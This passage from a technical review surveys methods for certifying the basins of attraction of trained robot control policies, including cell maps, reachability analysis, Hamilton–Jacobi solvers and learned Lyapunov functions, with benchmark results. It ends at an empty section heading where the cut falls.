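The length of the runs, τ, also matters. With cells 0.25 wide, the method works on the toy loop only for τ between ln 2 and ln 4, or 0.69 and 1.39. At τ = 0.5, the states have not moved far enough inwards to make up for the radius of the balls, so every cell has an arrow to the next one out and the guaranteed basin is empty. Above 1.39, L has grown so large that the same thing happens. Vieira and colleagues describe the first failure more generally, saying that if the runs are too short, the whole state space looks like a single attractor.

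With balls this large, the six cells of the guaranteed block can all reach one another, so the map proves that states in the block stay within 0.75 of zero but not that they converge to it. In one dimension the balls are unnecessary, because trajectories cannot overtake each other and a cell's image is therefore exactly the interval between the images of its two endpoints. Without the balls, the recurrent set shrinks to the cells within 0.25 of zero, where the loop obeys dx/dt = −x and does converge. The guaranteed basin is 37.5 percent with or without the balls.

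A cell map has no overall horizon, so it never counts a slow start as a failure, though slow starts near the edge end up in undecided cells. The map also makes estimates from random starts more precise. If we spend 1,000 rollouts only on the undecided quarter of the test region, the estimated share has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 rollouts over the whole region.

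### How much of a robot's basin the method finds

Vieira and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum with two state variables, a forward-only car with three, and an acrobot (a double pendulum with a motor only at the elbow) with four. Some controllers were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and others were linear-quadratic regulators (LQR) derived from a linearized model. To get reference answers, the researchers ran long rollouts from dense grids of starting states, with 3.1 million starts for the pendulum. They also compared their method with a learned Lyapunov function.

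| System and controller | Basin, share of state space | Found by cell map | Found by learned Lyapunov function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 38.6% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Pendulum, trained | 18.6% | 98.5% | 30.2% |
| Acrobot, LQR | 100% | 96.4% | 89.1% |
| Acrobot, trained then LQR | 100% | 98.8% | 13.8% |
| Car, LQR | 8.6% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Car, other hand-written rule | 70.7% | 86.7% | 10.2% |
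| Car, trained | 100% | 100% | 91.5% |

The last two columns give shares of the basin, not of the state space. The cell map found nearly all of the basin for both trained policies. In the reference column, training had no consistent effect on basin size. The trained pendulum policy's basin was about half the size of the LQR controller's, while the trained car policy recovered from every starting state.

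The zero for the car with LQR came from a grid that was too coarse. Even with about a million cells, the map showed a single recurrent set covering 74 percent of the state space. The car can't reverse, so some trajectories that start near the goal leave the region, which means the goal isn't an attractor. The competing methods labelled some of these starting states as safe, while the cell map gave no answer, which is the better error if someone will rely on the result.

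The claims about efficiency are weaker. Vieira and colleagues say the cell map is one or two orders of magnitude more efficient than the learned Lyapunov function. Their figures support this only for the pendulum, where the map took 6.6 million simulation steps against 342 million and 667 million. On the other systems, the cell map took between a fifth as many steps and about fifty times as many. It needed between one and two billion steps for the acrobot.

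### Compressing the state before mapping it

Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *MORALS*, try to limit the number of cells by building the map in a lower-dimensional space. They train three neural networks together on recorded rollouts. An encoder compresses the full state to two numbers, a decoder reconstructs the state from them, and a third network predicts how the two numbers change over time. The method then builds the Morse graph over a square region of this two-dimensional space. To classify a new start state, one encodes it and looks up its cell.

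The team applied the method to a simulated humanoid that gets up from the floor and has 67 state variables. Of the starts that the map labelled as successes, 91 percent succeeded (the precision), and the map correctly labelled 91 percent of all successful starts (the recall). For a real three-fingered hand that pushes a cube, with 96 variables, precision was 90 percent and recall was 97 percent.

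However, these policies succeed from most starts. When the researchers compressed the humanoid's state to three numbers instead of two, the map labelled the whole space as basin and scored 89 percent precision with 100 percent recall. So about 89 percent of the test starts succeeded, and the two-number map was barely more precise than a rule that calls every start a success.

Tests with weaker policies, which succeed on 50 to 65 percent of starts, are more informative. On a humanoid with limited speed, precision was 78 percent, clearly better than guessing. On a task where the hand lifts the cube, precision was 65 percent and recall was 100 percent, but labeling every start a success could have produced the same result. The best evidence for the method comes from a small system, a pendulum described by four variables, where the map reached 94 percent precision although at most 35 percent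 of starts succeeded.

With compression, the method also no longer proves its result, because two states with different outcomes can have the same code. Vieira and colleagues state that their estimate is not conservative. Enlarging the balls does not fix this. When they doubled L for the humanoid, precision rose only from 91 to 92 percent, while recall fell to 56 percent.

To estimate basin size from such a map, it is better to draw starts from the intended distribution, encode them and count the labels. The area of the coloured region is an unreliable measure because the encoder can stretch some parts of the state space and squeeze others. The label count has the usual sampling error plus the map's classification errors, which have to be checked against real rollouts.

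### Following a box of states through the network

A cell map runs the policy only at the corners of a cell and relies on L for the rest. Forward reachability instead bounds what the loop does to every state in the cell. At each step, it bounds the policy's output over the current set of states and then bounds the next states.

The simplest technique is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer, swapping them when a weight is negative. The toy policy can be written as the network ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1. For x between 0.5 and 0.75, the first unit lies between 2 and 2.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic therefore gives an action between 0.5 and 1.5, although the true action is exactly 1 throughout. The interval is too wide because its lower limit combines the first unit's value at x = 0.5 with the second's at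 x = 0.75, and its upper limit does the reverse.

Linear bounds avoid this by keeping each quantity as a function of x. Both units are active over the whole box, so the expression becomes (2x + 1) − (2x − 1) − 1 = 1, which is exact. If a unit's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, its output is not linear over that range, but it lies between the line αz, for any α from 0 to 1, and the line u(z − l)/(u − l). These two lines replace the unit when computing bounds for the next layer. If the resulting bounds are too loose, a program can split the problem at z = 0, since the unit is exactly linear in each half.

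The loop between policy and system causes a larger problem. Suppose the toy loop advances in steps of 0.1, so the next state is 1.1x − 0.1u. Near zero, u = 2x, so the next state is 0.9x and any box of states shrinks by 10 percent per step. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated, which makes this stable loop look unstable. If x lies between 0.2 and 0.3, then u lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next state appears to lie between 0.16 and 0.29, a box 30 percent wider than the first. After seven steps the computed width is 0.63, while the true width is 0.05.

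In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) carry bounds that are linear in the starting state through several time steps. Their program, CLIPPER, first computes interval boxes, which are faster, and uses the linear bounds where the boxes are too wide to prove the claim. It can also split the set of states partway through the run.

Rotation widens boxes too. The state of a swinging pole circles in the plane of angle and velocity. The smallest upright box that contains a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. If we redraw the box after every eighth of a turn, its area grows 256-fold in one full turn, even if the real set only rotates. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. Akinwande and colleagues think it explains why CLIPPER, which reports upright boxes, did worse on vehicles that turn than CORA, a tool that uses more flexible shapes. Another remedy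 is a Taylor model, which stores the set as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the error.

The system's equations can loosen the bounds more than the network does. On one steering benchmark with 500 neurons, CLIPPER's first pass found only seven whose input could be positive or negative, and most of the looseness came from the vehicle's equations. Across the whole benchmark suite, the program never selected a neuron to split.

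### Proving convergence by entry into a known set

Bounds over a finite time can't prove convergence by themselves, but they can show that a state enters an invariant set whose states are already known to converge. If the loop is subject to disturbances, *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) requires that no permitted disturbance can carry a state out of the set. Given a local proof of convergence for such a set, the whole original cell belongs to the basin if the bound on its reachable set lies entirely inside the invariant set at some moment, even if the bound widens afterward.

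This also shortens the runs. In the toy loop, the states between −1/2 and 1/2 form such a set. A run from a positive start therefore only has to reach 1/2, which it does within time T if the start is no greater than 1 − e^(−T)/2. With exact bounds and T = 5, the proof covers starts up to 0.997, or 49.8 percent of the test region. The earlier test with the same horizon gave 41.6 percent because it required every run to come within 0.01 of zero.

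In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues carry out the whole procedure for a wheeled robot that follows a path. The robot's state consists of its distance from the path and its heading error. They first look for the largest ellipse around zero error in which they can prove that neighbouring trajectories approach each other. Then they treat the entire state space as one cell and bound its reachable set over 3.5 seconds. If the bound stays within 1 metre of the path and enters the ellipse, they keep the cell. Otherwise they split it in two and try again, up to ten times. The proved region is much larger than the ellipse and can be irregular in shape.

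Analyzing one controller setting took about 100 minutes on a laptop, for two state variables and a simple hand-written steering rule. Jäger and colleagues chose a simple rule because it keeps the bounds tight.

Their experiments also show how much the guarantee depends on the model. They used the proved controller as a backup for another controller, whose steering they deliberately reversed. The backup took over if the state predicted one control period ahead fell outside the proved region. In 4,000 simulated runs with the equations from the proof, the robot never strayed more than 1 metre from the path. Under the same rule, the real robot strayed 5 to 11 metres. Predicting 15 periods ahead brought its largest error below 0.7 metres. The proof was correct for its equations, but they left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay.

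### Working backwards from the target

Backward reachability starts from the target and computes all the states that lead to it. Choose a function ℓ(s) that is negative inside the target set, zero on its edge and positive outside. Let V(s, t) be the smallest value that ℓ takes along the rollout that is in state s at time t, from then until the horizon T. The rollout reaches the target in time exactly when V is zero or negative. If the closed loop obeys ds/dt = f(s), V solves the Hamilton–Jacobi equation

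min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(s), ℓ(s) − V } = 0, with V(s, T) = ℓ(s).

When the trajectory has yet to reach its closest point to the target, V is constant along it and the first term is zero. When the state is already as close as it will get, V equals ℓ and the second term is zero. Solving the equation backwards from T gives V for all starting states at once.

In the toy loop, take the states between −1/2 and 1/2 as the target, so that ℓ(x) = |x| − 1/2. For starts below 1 that do not arrive in time, the solution is

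V(x, t) = 1/2 − (1 − x)e^(T − t).

At t = 0 this is zero at x = 1 − e^(−T)/2, which is the edge that the forward calculation gave.

Replacing ∇V · f in the equation with its maximum over all permitted disturbances gives the starts that reach the target under every one of those disturbances. Replacing the policy's action with the best possible one at each state gives the starts from which some controller could reach the target in time. This second set is common in the literature and easy to mistake for the basin of a particular policy, which can be smaller but not larger. For the toy loop, the set and the policy's basin are the same, because no controller with the same motor can recover from beyond 1.

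*Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) describes the classical solvers, which work on a grid of states and times, as accurate but restricted to relatively low dimensions. With 100 points per axis, a grid over four state variables has 100 million points. A grid over six variables has a trillion points, which take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each, and a grid over twelve has 10^24.

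DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) gives its form as

V(s, t) = ℓ(s) + (T − t)Π(s, t),

where Π is the network. At t = T the second term vanishes, so the final condition holds exactly. Training picks random states and times and adjusts the network to reduce the amount by which V violates the equation. It starts near the horizon and slowly moves backwards in time.

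The network's size does not have to grow exponentially with the dimension. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) mentions demonstrations of DeepReach on systems with up to 10 dimensions. It also reports that training gets much harder when the system must avoid some states on its way to the target, because the training signal almost vanishes over most of the state space. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), Feng, Sahin and colleagues avoid the gradient of V by learning in discrete time steps. They report accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions.

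A trained V is only an estimate, though. As *ConDR* (2026) points out, it equals the true function only if the equation holds everywhere, and training checks only a sample of points. *ConDR* therefore trains the network so that the computed set tends to be larger than the true one. This is the safe kind of error for a set of states that lead to a crash, but the wrong kind for a basin, because an inner estimate must lie inside the true basin. Applying the method to the failure states and keeping the remaining states would only give starts that avoid failure within the horizon, and trajectories from these may still get stuck away from the target.

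### What the tools could handle in 2026

The best public record of the limits is a yearly competition for programs that verify control loops with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four programs attempted 12 benchmarks. None of the controllers had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The table gives the time three of the programs took to verify some of the harder cases.

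| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 s | 135 s | Not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not verified |

The number of state variables alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to verify. The docking problem has only four, but it remains unsolved because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the bounds it computed grew rapidly. Training also affects difficulty. The two navigation policies have the same size and task, but CORA verified one 180 times faster because it was trained on sets of uncertain states instead of single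 points.

Frequent control steps are another obstacle because the bounds can widen at each one. The competition's cart-pole policy acts every 0.02 seconds and has to hold the pole almost still from the eighth second to the tenth, so the bounds must cover 500 steps. Only CORA verified it, after shrinking each side of the start box to 40 percent of its length, which left 2.6 percent of the volume. The remaining box is about six million times smaller than the one in which Xu and Tran tested different cart-pole policies.

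The programs don't always verify the same closed loop, either. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that a pendulum policy meets its specification when it holds each action for 0.05 seconds. The fourth program, immrax, models the policy as acting continuously and found that the policy fails the specification. Akinwande and colleagues advanced the same benchmark in discrete steps and also found a failure. A published proof therefore needs to include the same details about timing and numerics as a published estimate.

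CLIPPER extends these limits somewhat. It produced results for 10 of 12 discrete-time instances from the 2025 competition, compared with 8 for CORA. It computed the reachable set of a 12-variable aeroplane model in 15 seconds. No program in that comparison solved the discrete-time quadrotor instance.

Verifying one box of starting states is also a much smaller job than measuring a basin. In the quadrotor benchmark, the positions and velocities start within 0.4 of zero, but the three angles and three rotation rates start at exactly zero. The box therefore has no volume in the 12-dimensional state space, and the proof concerns only the altitude. Even if CORA could verify a full 12-dimensional box in the same 33 seconds, covering a test region with ten boxes along each axis would take a trillion proofs, or about a million years on one machine.

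## Learning a Lyapunov function for a trained policy

A reachability tool must follow a box of states through the whole run, and its bounds can widen at every step. With a Lyapunov function, researchers only need to check a single step. The function assigns each state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number falls at every step throughout a suitable region, every run that starts there ends at the target. Nobody knows such a function in advance for a trained policy, so researchers train a second neural network to act as one.

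### The conditions and the region they prove

Write F for the rule that takes one state of the closed loop to the next, and put the target at zero. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function on a region if V(0) = 0 and, for every other state s in the region,

V(s) > 0 and V(F(s)) < V(s).

In continuous time, the second condition becomes dV/dt < 0 along the trajectory.

These conditions identify part of the basin through a sublevel set of V, which is the set of all states where V is at most some level c. If this set is bounded and lies wholly inside the region where V falls, a run that starts in it can't leave, because V would have to rise above c. V also can't level off above zero. For any positive threshold, V falls by at least some fixed positive amount per step while the state is in the set and V is at or above the threshold, so V drops below the threshold after finitely many steps.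 V therefore tends to zero and the state tends to the target, so the sublevel set is an inner estimate of the basin.

The function V = x² works for the toy loop. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = 2x(x − sat(2x)),

which equals −2x² for x between −1/2 and 1/2, and −2|x|(1 − |x|) from there out to 1 on either side. It is zero at ±1 and positive beyond. So x² falls at every state between −1 and 1 except the target, and the sublevel sets with c below 1 together fill the whole basin. The proof needs no rollouts and no horizon.

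The proved region also depends on where the engineer checks the conditions. If the engineer checks only the states from −1/2 to 1/2, where the motor is below its limit and the loop is linear, the largest sublevel set that fits is x² ≤ 1/4. This set covers half the basin, although the policy and the function are unchanged.

### Why a falling function is not enough

A state can lie in the region where V falls and still be outside the basin. Suppose two independent copies of the toy loop have states x and y. The basin is the square where x and y are both between −1 and 1, since both states have to return to 0. Let V = x² + y². At x = 1.05 and y = 0.5, V falls at first, because y moves toward 0 and lowers V at a rate of 0.5, while x drifts slowly away from 0 and raises V at a rate of only 0.1. But this state is outside the basin, because x is past 1 and will never return.

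The sublevel set excludes this starting state because any disc that contains it also contains the state x = 1.1, y = 0, where V grows. The largest disc on which V falls everywhere has radius 1 and covers 78.5 percent of the square. With twelve copies of the loop, the share drops to 0.033 percent, which is the fraction of a twelve-dimensional cube filled by the largest ball that fits inside it.

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, call this problem a shape mismatch. The sublevel sets of a quadratic Lyapunov function are ellipsoids, which can fit a basin badly. In the example, using the larger of |x| and |y| as the Lyapunov function would prove that the whole square is in the basin. More complicated polynomials allow more shapes, but Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, point out that some very simple systems have no polynomial Lyapunov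 function of any degree, even though every state converges. Neural networks can represent many more shapes, which is the main reason for using them here.

### Training the network

Richards and colleagues train only the Lyapunov function, for a given policy, while Chang and colleagues train a controller and a Lyapunov function together. Most later methods follow one of these two papers. The training has four parts.

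V must be positive away from the target, but the output of an ordinary network can be zero or negative there. The form of the network can prevent this. Richards and colleagues define V as the sum of the squared outputs of a network and constrain each layer so that only a zero input gives a zero output, which makes V positive away from the target for any weights. Long and colleagues get the same result by subtracting the network's output at the target, taking the absolute value and adding a small multiple of the squared distance to the target.

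The second part is a penalty for failing the conditions. Chang and colleagues use the average, over sampled states, of

max(0, −V) + max(0, dV/dt) + V(0)².

Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce a loss called the Lyapunov risk, which is zero for every true Lyapunov function. But a risk of zero on a sample doesn't prove that the Lyapunov conditions hold everywhere, since they can fail between the sampled states.

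The third part is therefore a search for counterexamples, states where a condition fails. The search adds them to the training data, and training continues. Chang and colleagues use a constraint solver that either proves that no counterexample exists or returns a candidate, which may be a false alarm. They leave out a tiny ball around the target, where rounding errors would dominate. *PolarNet* (2026) contrasts such solvers with a faster approximate search by gradient, which starts from a random state and repeatedly moves it in the direction that increases V(F(s)) − V(s). *Neural-NPV Control* uses the gradient search because solvers need a lot of computation, and then refines the region in a second stage guided by the sublevel sets. The gradient search can miss counterexamples, so a proof still requires formal verification afterwards.

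The last part is the choice of level. The sublevel set should be as large as possible without containing a counterexample or touching the edge of the region that the engineer checked. The second requirement is easy to overlook. Consider the function

V(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴)

on the toy loop. It rises from zero to a peak at x = 1 and then falls again. States below 1 move down the inner slope, and states above 1 run away down the outer slope. The Lyapunov risk is zero over the whole test region from −2 to 2, yet half of these states diverge. At the edges of the test region V is 4/17. Below that level, the states in the test region that belong to the sublevel set all lie between −1/2 and 1/2, and the estimate is safe. Above it, the set includes states that escape.

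Richards and colleagues enlarge the region in stages. They start with a small sublevel set, simulate from states in the gap between it and a slightly larger one, and label each state by whether it returned. They then train V so that a sublevel set includes the states that returned and excludes the others. They use the rollouts to choose where to expand, but keep only what passes the test of decrease.

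Chang and colleagues can also enlarge the region by changing the controller, which starts as a linear-quadratic regulator. *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, a 2025 review, reports that their regions were in some cases 600 percent larger than those usually guaranteed for such regulators. That gain comes from both a better controller and a better certificate. Measuring an existing policy requires keeping it fixed, as Richards and colleagues do.

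### A function that is finite exactly on the basin

Penalizing failures leaves V mostly undetermined, because a closed loop has infinitely many Lyapunov functions and most of them prove only part of the basin. One way to fix the choice is to add up a cost along the whole run:

V(s) = ℓ(s)² + ℓ(F(s))² + ℓ(F(F(s)))² + …,

where ℓ is the distance from the target. If the run never settles at the target, the sum is infinite. If the run converges exponentially, the terms shrink like a geometric series and the sum is finite. So when the target attracts nearby states exponentially, this accumulated cost is finite on the basin and nowhere else. Control theorists call it a maximal Lyapunov function, because its sublevel sets can grow to fill the whole basin.

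Convergence to zero is not enough to make the sum finite, so the assumption of exponential convergence can't simply be dropped. Under the rule F(z) = z/(1 + z²), every start converges to zero and is therefore in the basin. But for any nonzero start, z² shrinks only like 1/(2k) after k steps, so the sum of z² along the trajectory is infinite.

Separating the first term of the sum gives a one-step equation:

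V(s) = ℓ(s)² + V(F(s)).

V therefore falls by exactly ℓ(s)² at each step. A network can learn to satisfy this equation from pairs of successive states, without long rollouts.

For the toy loop, the sum becomes an integral of x² over time. The result is x²/2 for starts up to 1/2, and for starts between 1/2 and 1 it is

V(x) = 3/4 − x − x²/2 − ln(2(1 − x)).

| Start | Accumulated cost V | W = 1 − e^(−V) |
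|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.118 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.652 |
| 0.99 | 3.18 | 0.958 |
| 0.999 | 5.47 | 0.996 |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 1 |

The last column is a rescaling that goes back to the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov. W runs from 0 at the target to 1 at the edge of the basin, and stays at 1 outside. In continuous time it satisfies Zubov's equation, which for the toy loop is dW/dt = −x²(1 − W). The version for discrete steps is

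1 − W(F(s)) = e^(ℓ(s)²) (1 − W(s)),

which is the one-step equation for V written in terms of W. Solving it gives the basin as the set where W is below 1.

*Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) derives such an equation for runs that must also stay within a safe set, and shows that its solution is unique and continuous over the whole state space. The paper then trains a network to satisfy the equation and checks the trained network with standard verification tools. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) extends the approach to systems with disturbances and to targets that are sets rather than points.

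A trained network only approximates the solution. Its output is finite everywhere, so the engineer can't find the edge of the basin by looking for where V becomes infinite. The engineer still has to test whether V decreases along trajectories and choose a level of V.

### Why the policy's own value function may not qualify

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a second network, the critic, to estimate the total future cost from each state. If the critic were a Lyapunov function, training the policy would also produce the certificate.

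The difficulty is the discount factor γ, which shrinks later costs. The discounted value J satisfies J(s) = ℓ(s) + γJ(F(s)), where ℓ now stands for the cost of one step. Rearranging shows that J falls at a step only if

ℓ(s) > (1 − γ)J(s).

Suppose a run has a cost of 1 at the current step, 10 at the next and 0 after that. The undiscounted total of the remaining costs falls from 11 to 10 to 0. With γ = 0.5, the value rises from 6 to 10 after one step, even though the run succeeds. With γ = 0.99, it falls from 10.9 to 10. For typical discount factors, the condition therefore fails only where the current cost is very small compared with the future cost.

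A second problem remains even when γ is close to 1. If the cost per step is bounded, the discounted value is finite everywhere, including at states from which the policy never recovers, so the edge of the basin can't be located by finding where the value becomes infinite.

Long and colleagues relax the requirement that V fall at every step. They look M steps ahead and require only that a weighted average of the next M values be lower than the present one:

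(σ₁V(s₁) + … + σ_M V(s_M))/M < V(s),

where s₁ to s_M are the next M states, and the weights σ are nonnegative and average at least 1. At least one of the next M values must then be lower than the present one. The argument can restart from that state, so the values along the restarts tend to zero. In the example with γ = 0.5, equal weights over two steps give an average of 5, which is below 6, and the value passes the test.

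The optimal policy stabilizes the earlier system, whose state doubles at each step, only when γ is above 1/3. An older one-step method that adds a quadratic correction to the value function proves stability only above 0.809. The two-step condition lowers this threshold to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it close to 1/3. In this one-variable system, x² falls whenever the loop is stable, so the gap between these thresholds and 1/3 comes from the method of proof, which never uses the policy's actual gain.

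For neural policies, Long and colleagues add a trained correction to the critic and train another network to choose the weights. They tested policies that swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, tasks in which the state often has to move away from the target before reaching it. With M = 15 for the pendulum, the condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for policies from three algorithms. With M = 20 for the cart and pole, it held at all one million sampled states for two policies. They left out a third policy because it failed to balance the pole from some starts. Training the certificate took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and 4 hours for the cart.

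This is good evidence that the condition holds almost everywhere in the tested range. By the 3/N rule, the share of pendulum states that violate it is at most about 0.03 percent. But checking the condition on samples does not prove it, and Long and colleagues did not derive a basin size for these policies.

They did report proved regions in a separate experiment, which trained small controllers together with their certificates. Dividing their volumes by the volumes of their test regions gives these shares:

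| System | State variables | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 7.4% | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 60.6% | 65.1% | 66.5% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

Looking further ahead doubled the region for the pendulum but helped only slightly elsewhere, and it made verification slower. Each column is for a newly trained controller, so the gains may come partly from larger basins and partly from certificates that cover more of the basin. The volumes alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

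### Certifying 48 trained policies

Tariq and colleagues ran the most thorough test on policies that were already trained. Their policies turn or move a rigid body to a goal in four tasks: rotation in the plane (one state variable), rotation in space (three), position and orientation together in the plane (three), and position and orientation together in space (six). The policy commands a small movement at every step, and the model carries it out exactly, with no inertia. For each task, they trained three policies with each of four standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO, SAC and TD3), for a total of 48. They then corrected each policy to rest at the goal. After this correction, 39 policies passed the local stability test and went on to the main experiment.

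They trained a network to satisfy the one-step equation for the accumulated cost. This is hard near the goal, because the required decrease in V per step shrinks to zero while the network's error does not. So they fixed V near the goal to the exact quadratic form from the linearized loop, which is x²/2 for the toy loop, and blended it into the network farther out. Other terms in the loss penalize counterexamples and raise V just outside the test region so that low sublevel sets stay inside it.

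To choose the level, they evaluated 1.2 million sampled states and set it just below the lowest value of V at any failure. They then ran a gradient search from 32,768 states to find failures that the samples had missed, and lowered the level whenever it found one. The first run of this search lowered the level on 59 of the 94 closed loops they evaluated, so random sampling alone would have given too large a region on most of them.

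They compared the result with two simple functions, the squared distance and the quadratic Lyapunov function of the linearized loop. As a reference, they used the accumulated cost itself, which they computed by simulating 3,000 steps from each sampled state.

On 31 of the 39 policies, the learned function, both quadratic functions and the reference each covered the entire test region. On the other eight, the learned function gave a larger region than either quadratic function, and on six of those the difference was more than one percentage point. In the most extreme case, a policy for rotation in space, both quadratic functions covered less than 0.01 percent of the starts, while the learned function covered the whole test region. The learned function recovered at least 99 percent of the reference region on 38 policies and 81 percent on the remaining one.

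So many ties occurred because the test region was too small to show any difference. The coordinates that Tariq and colleagues use break down at a half-turn, so they restricted the test to a ball that allows rotations of up to 157.5 degrees. The ball holds 87.6, 75.4, 82.0 and 65.1 percent of the starts in the four tasks, and every sampled start inside it converged for every policy. The 65.1 percent reported for a policy that moves a body in space is therefore just the share of starts inside the ball. Simulation from the full start distribution gave a success rate of 100 percent for 37 policies and at least 99.97 percent for the other two. These regions are a poor basis for ranking the policies or estimating the size of their basins.

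One of the TRPO policies has a basin that ends inside the ball. If a continuous policy for planar rotation turns the body back towards the goal from both sides, the turning direction must reverse somewhere on the far side, and the body can rest there. Tariq and colleagues prove that such a second rest point exists for rotation in any number of dimensions. For this policy, it lies 2.696 radians from the goal, while the ball extends to 2.749. The learned region ends before the rest point, but both quadratic regions extend past it by 8 millionths of a radian. They are therefore not inner estimates of the basin, although sampling 200,000 starts did not reveal the error.

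### When the actuators are wrong

Tariq and colleagues then changed the closed loops without retraining the policies. In some tests, the actuators multiplied every commanded movement by a factor from 0.5 to 1.5, or each of its components by a separate factor. In others, the actuators carried out the movement along axes rotated by 5 to 40 degrees. They kept the 55 of these 300 loops on which the better quadratic function fell at least 5 percentage points short of the part of the ball that converged in simulation. All 55 belong to the two tasks that combine position and orientation.

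They also added a neural baseline that uses the same network but trains it only to avoid violating the conditions. This baseline omits the one-step equation and the later refinement rounds that focus training on the remaining violations.

| Function | Median share of the reference region | Loops where the accumulated cost gave a larger region |
|---|---|---|
| Learned accumulated cost | 99.9% | |
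| Neural baseline | 73.0% | 49 of 55 |
| Squared distance | 59.1% | 55 of 55 |
| Quadratic function of the linearized loop | 58.5% | 55 of 55 |

On the remaining six loops, the neural baseline tied on five and did better on one, by 0.8 percentage points. It produced no region for eight loops in the six-variable task.

The comparison with the quadratic functions is less impressive than it looks, because Tariq and colleagues selected loops on which those functions do badly. There was less room for improvement on the other 245 loops. The comparison with the neural baseline is fairer, because the selection does not depend on how that baseline performed. But 44 of the 55 selected loops come from only five policies, so they are far from 55 independent tests.

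Further experiments show which part of the training matters. On two of five loops, every version of the method covered the whole ball. The other three, all in the six-variable task, gave the following shares of the start distribution:

| Version | Policy A | Policy B | Policy A, movements × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.5% | 65.1% | 58.6% |
| Without the one-step equation | 9.9% | 63.8% | 0.0% |
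| Fitted to simulated total costs | 8.5% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| Without refinement | 49.4% | 51.2% | 43.6% |
| Without the exact quadratic part | 53.6% | 64.9% | 49.3% |
| Reference | 65.1% | 65.1% | 65.1% |

The version in the third row surprisingly fails even though its training target is the right function. This is probably because the conditions depend on small differences between neighbouring values of V. A network can match the totals to within a few percent and still get those differences wrong, whereas training on the one-step equation fits them directly.

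The experiments with faulty actuators also show that a small certified region is weak evidence of a small basin. Tariq and colleagues took the regions they had computed for the healthy actuators and checked them on the faulty loops. On 21 of the 32 loops with rotated axes, including all 16 at 30 and 40 degrees, the conditions failed at some sampled states, but every sampled start in those regions still reached the goal. The old function was no longer a valid certificate, even though the basin had not noticeably shrunk. On the eight loops where the neural baseline gave no region, every sampled start in the ball also converged.

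The missing inertia matters less than one might expect, at least in simulation. Tariq and colleagues ran one policy on a simulated small satellite and another on a simulated underwater vehicle, with conventional controllers carrying out each commanded movement. None of 200 runs on either vehicle left the estimated region. The underwater vehicle also stayed inside the recomputed regions on all 28 faulty loops, but one run left an old region at 40 degrees. The simulations did not include currents or other disturbances.

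### What the training time buys

Training and refining the function took 2.5 to 6.7 hours per faulty loop on two processor threads. Computing the reference region by simulation took 18 to 48 minutes. Random rollouts are much faster than either if the only goal is to estimate the basin's share of the starts. A run of 600 steps takes at most a millisecond in this model, so 10,000 starts take about ten seconds and give a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

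A learned function is worth the extra time when the condition must hold for every state in a region. For planar rotation, Tariq and colleagues used interval arithmetic to prove that it holds throughout the regions. For the other three tasks they relied on samples and searches, and no trained network is known to be accurate enough for their general theorem to apply. The theorem requires an error below 0.005 on a function with values up to 265, and the networks' median errors ranged from 0.05 to 6.7 percent.

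The learned function also makes thorough searches practical. Evaluating it takes about 2 or 3 microseconds per state, more than a thousand times faster than simulating 3,000 steps. One round of the gradient search takes about 26 minutes on the learned function, and Tariq and colleagues estimate that it would take about 8 days on the simulated one. They did try a random search, which needs less computation, on three of the reference regions. It found failures that reduced one region from 63.5 to 60.5 percent of the starts, which raised the learned function's share of that region from 93.7 to 98.2 percent.

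## Verifying a learned certificate and measuring what it misses

A learned Lyapunov function is only a candidate until someone shows that it decreases at every state in the region, and testing more states cannot show this. Tariq and colleagues' gradient search often found violations that random sampling had missed, and it may have missed others. A verifier rules out violations over whole regions, but the region it can verify is often much smaller than the basin, so measuring how much of the basin the certificate leaves out is also useful.

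### Finding no counterexample and proving that none exists

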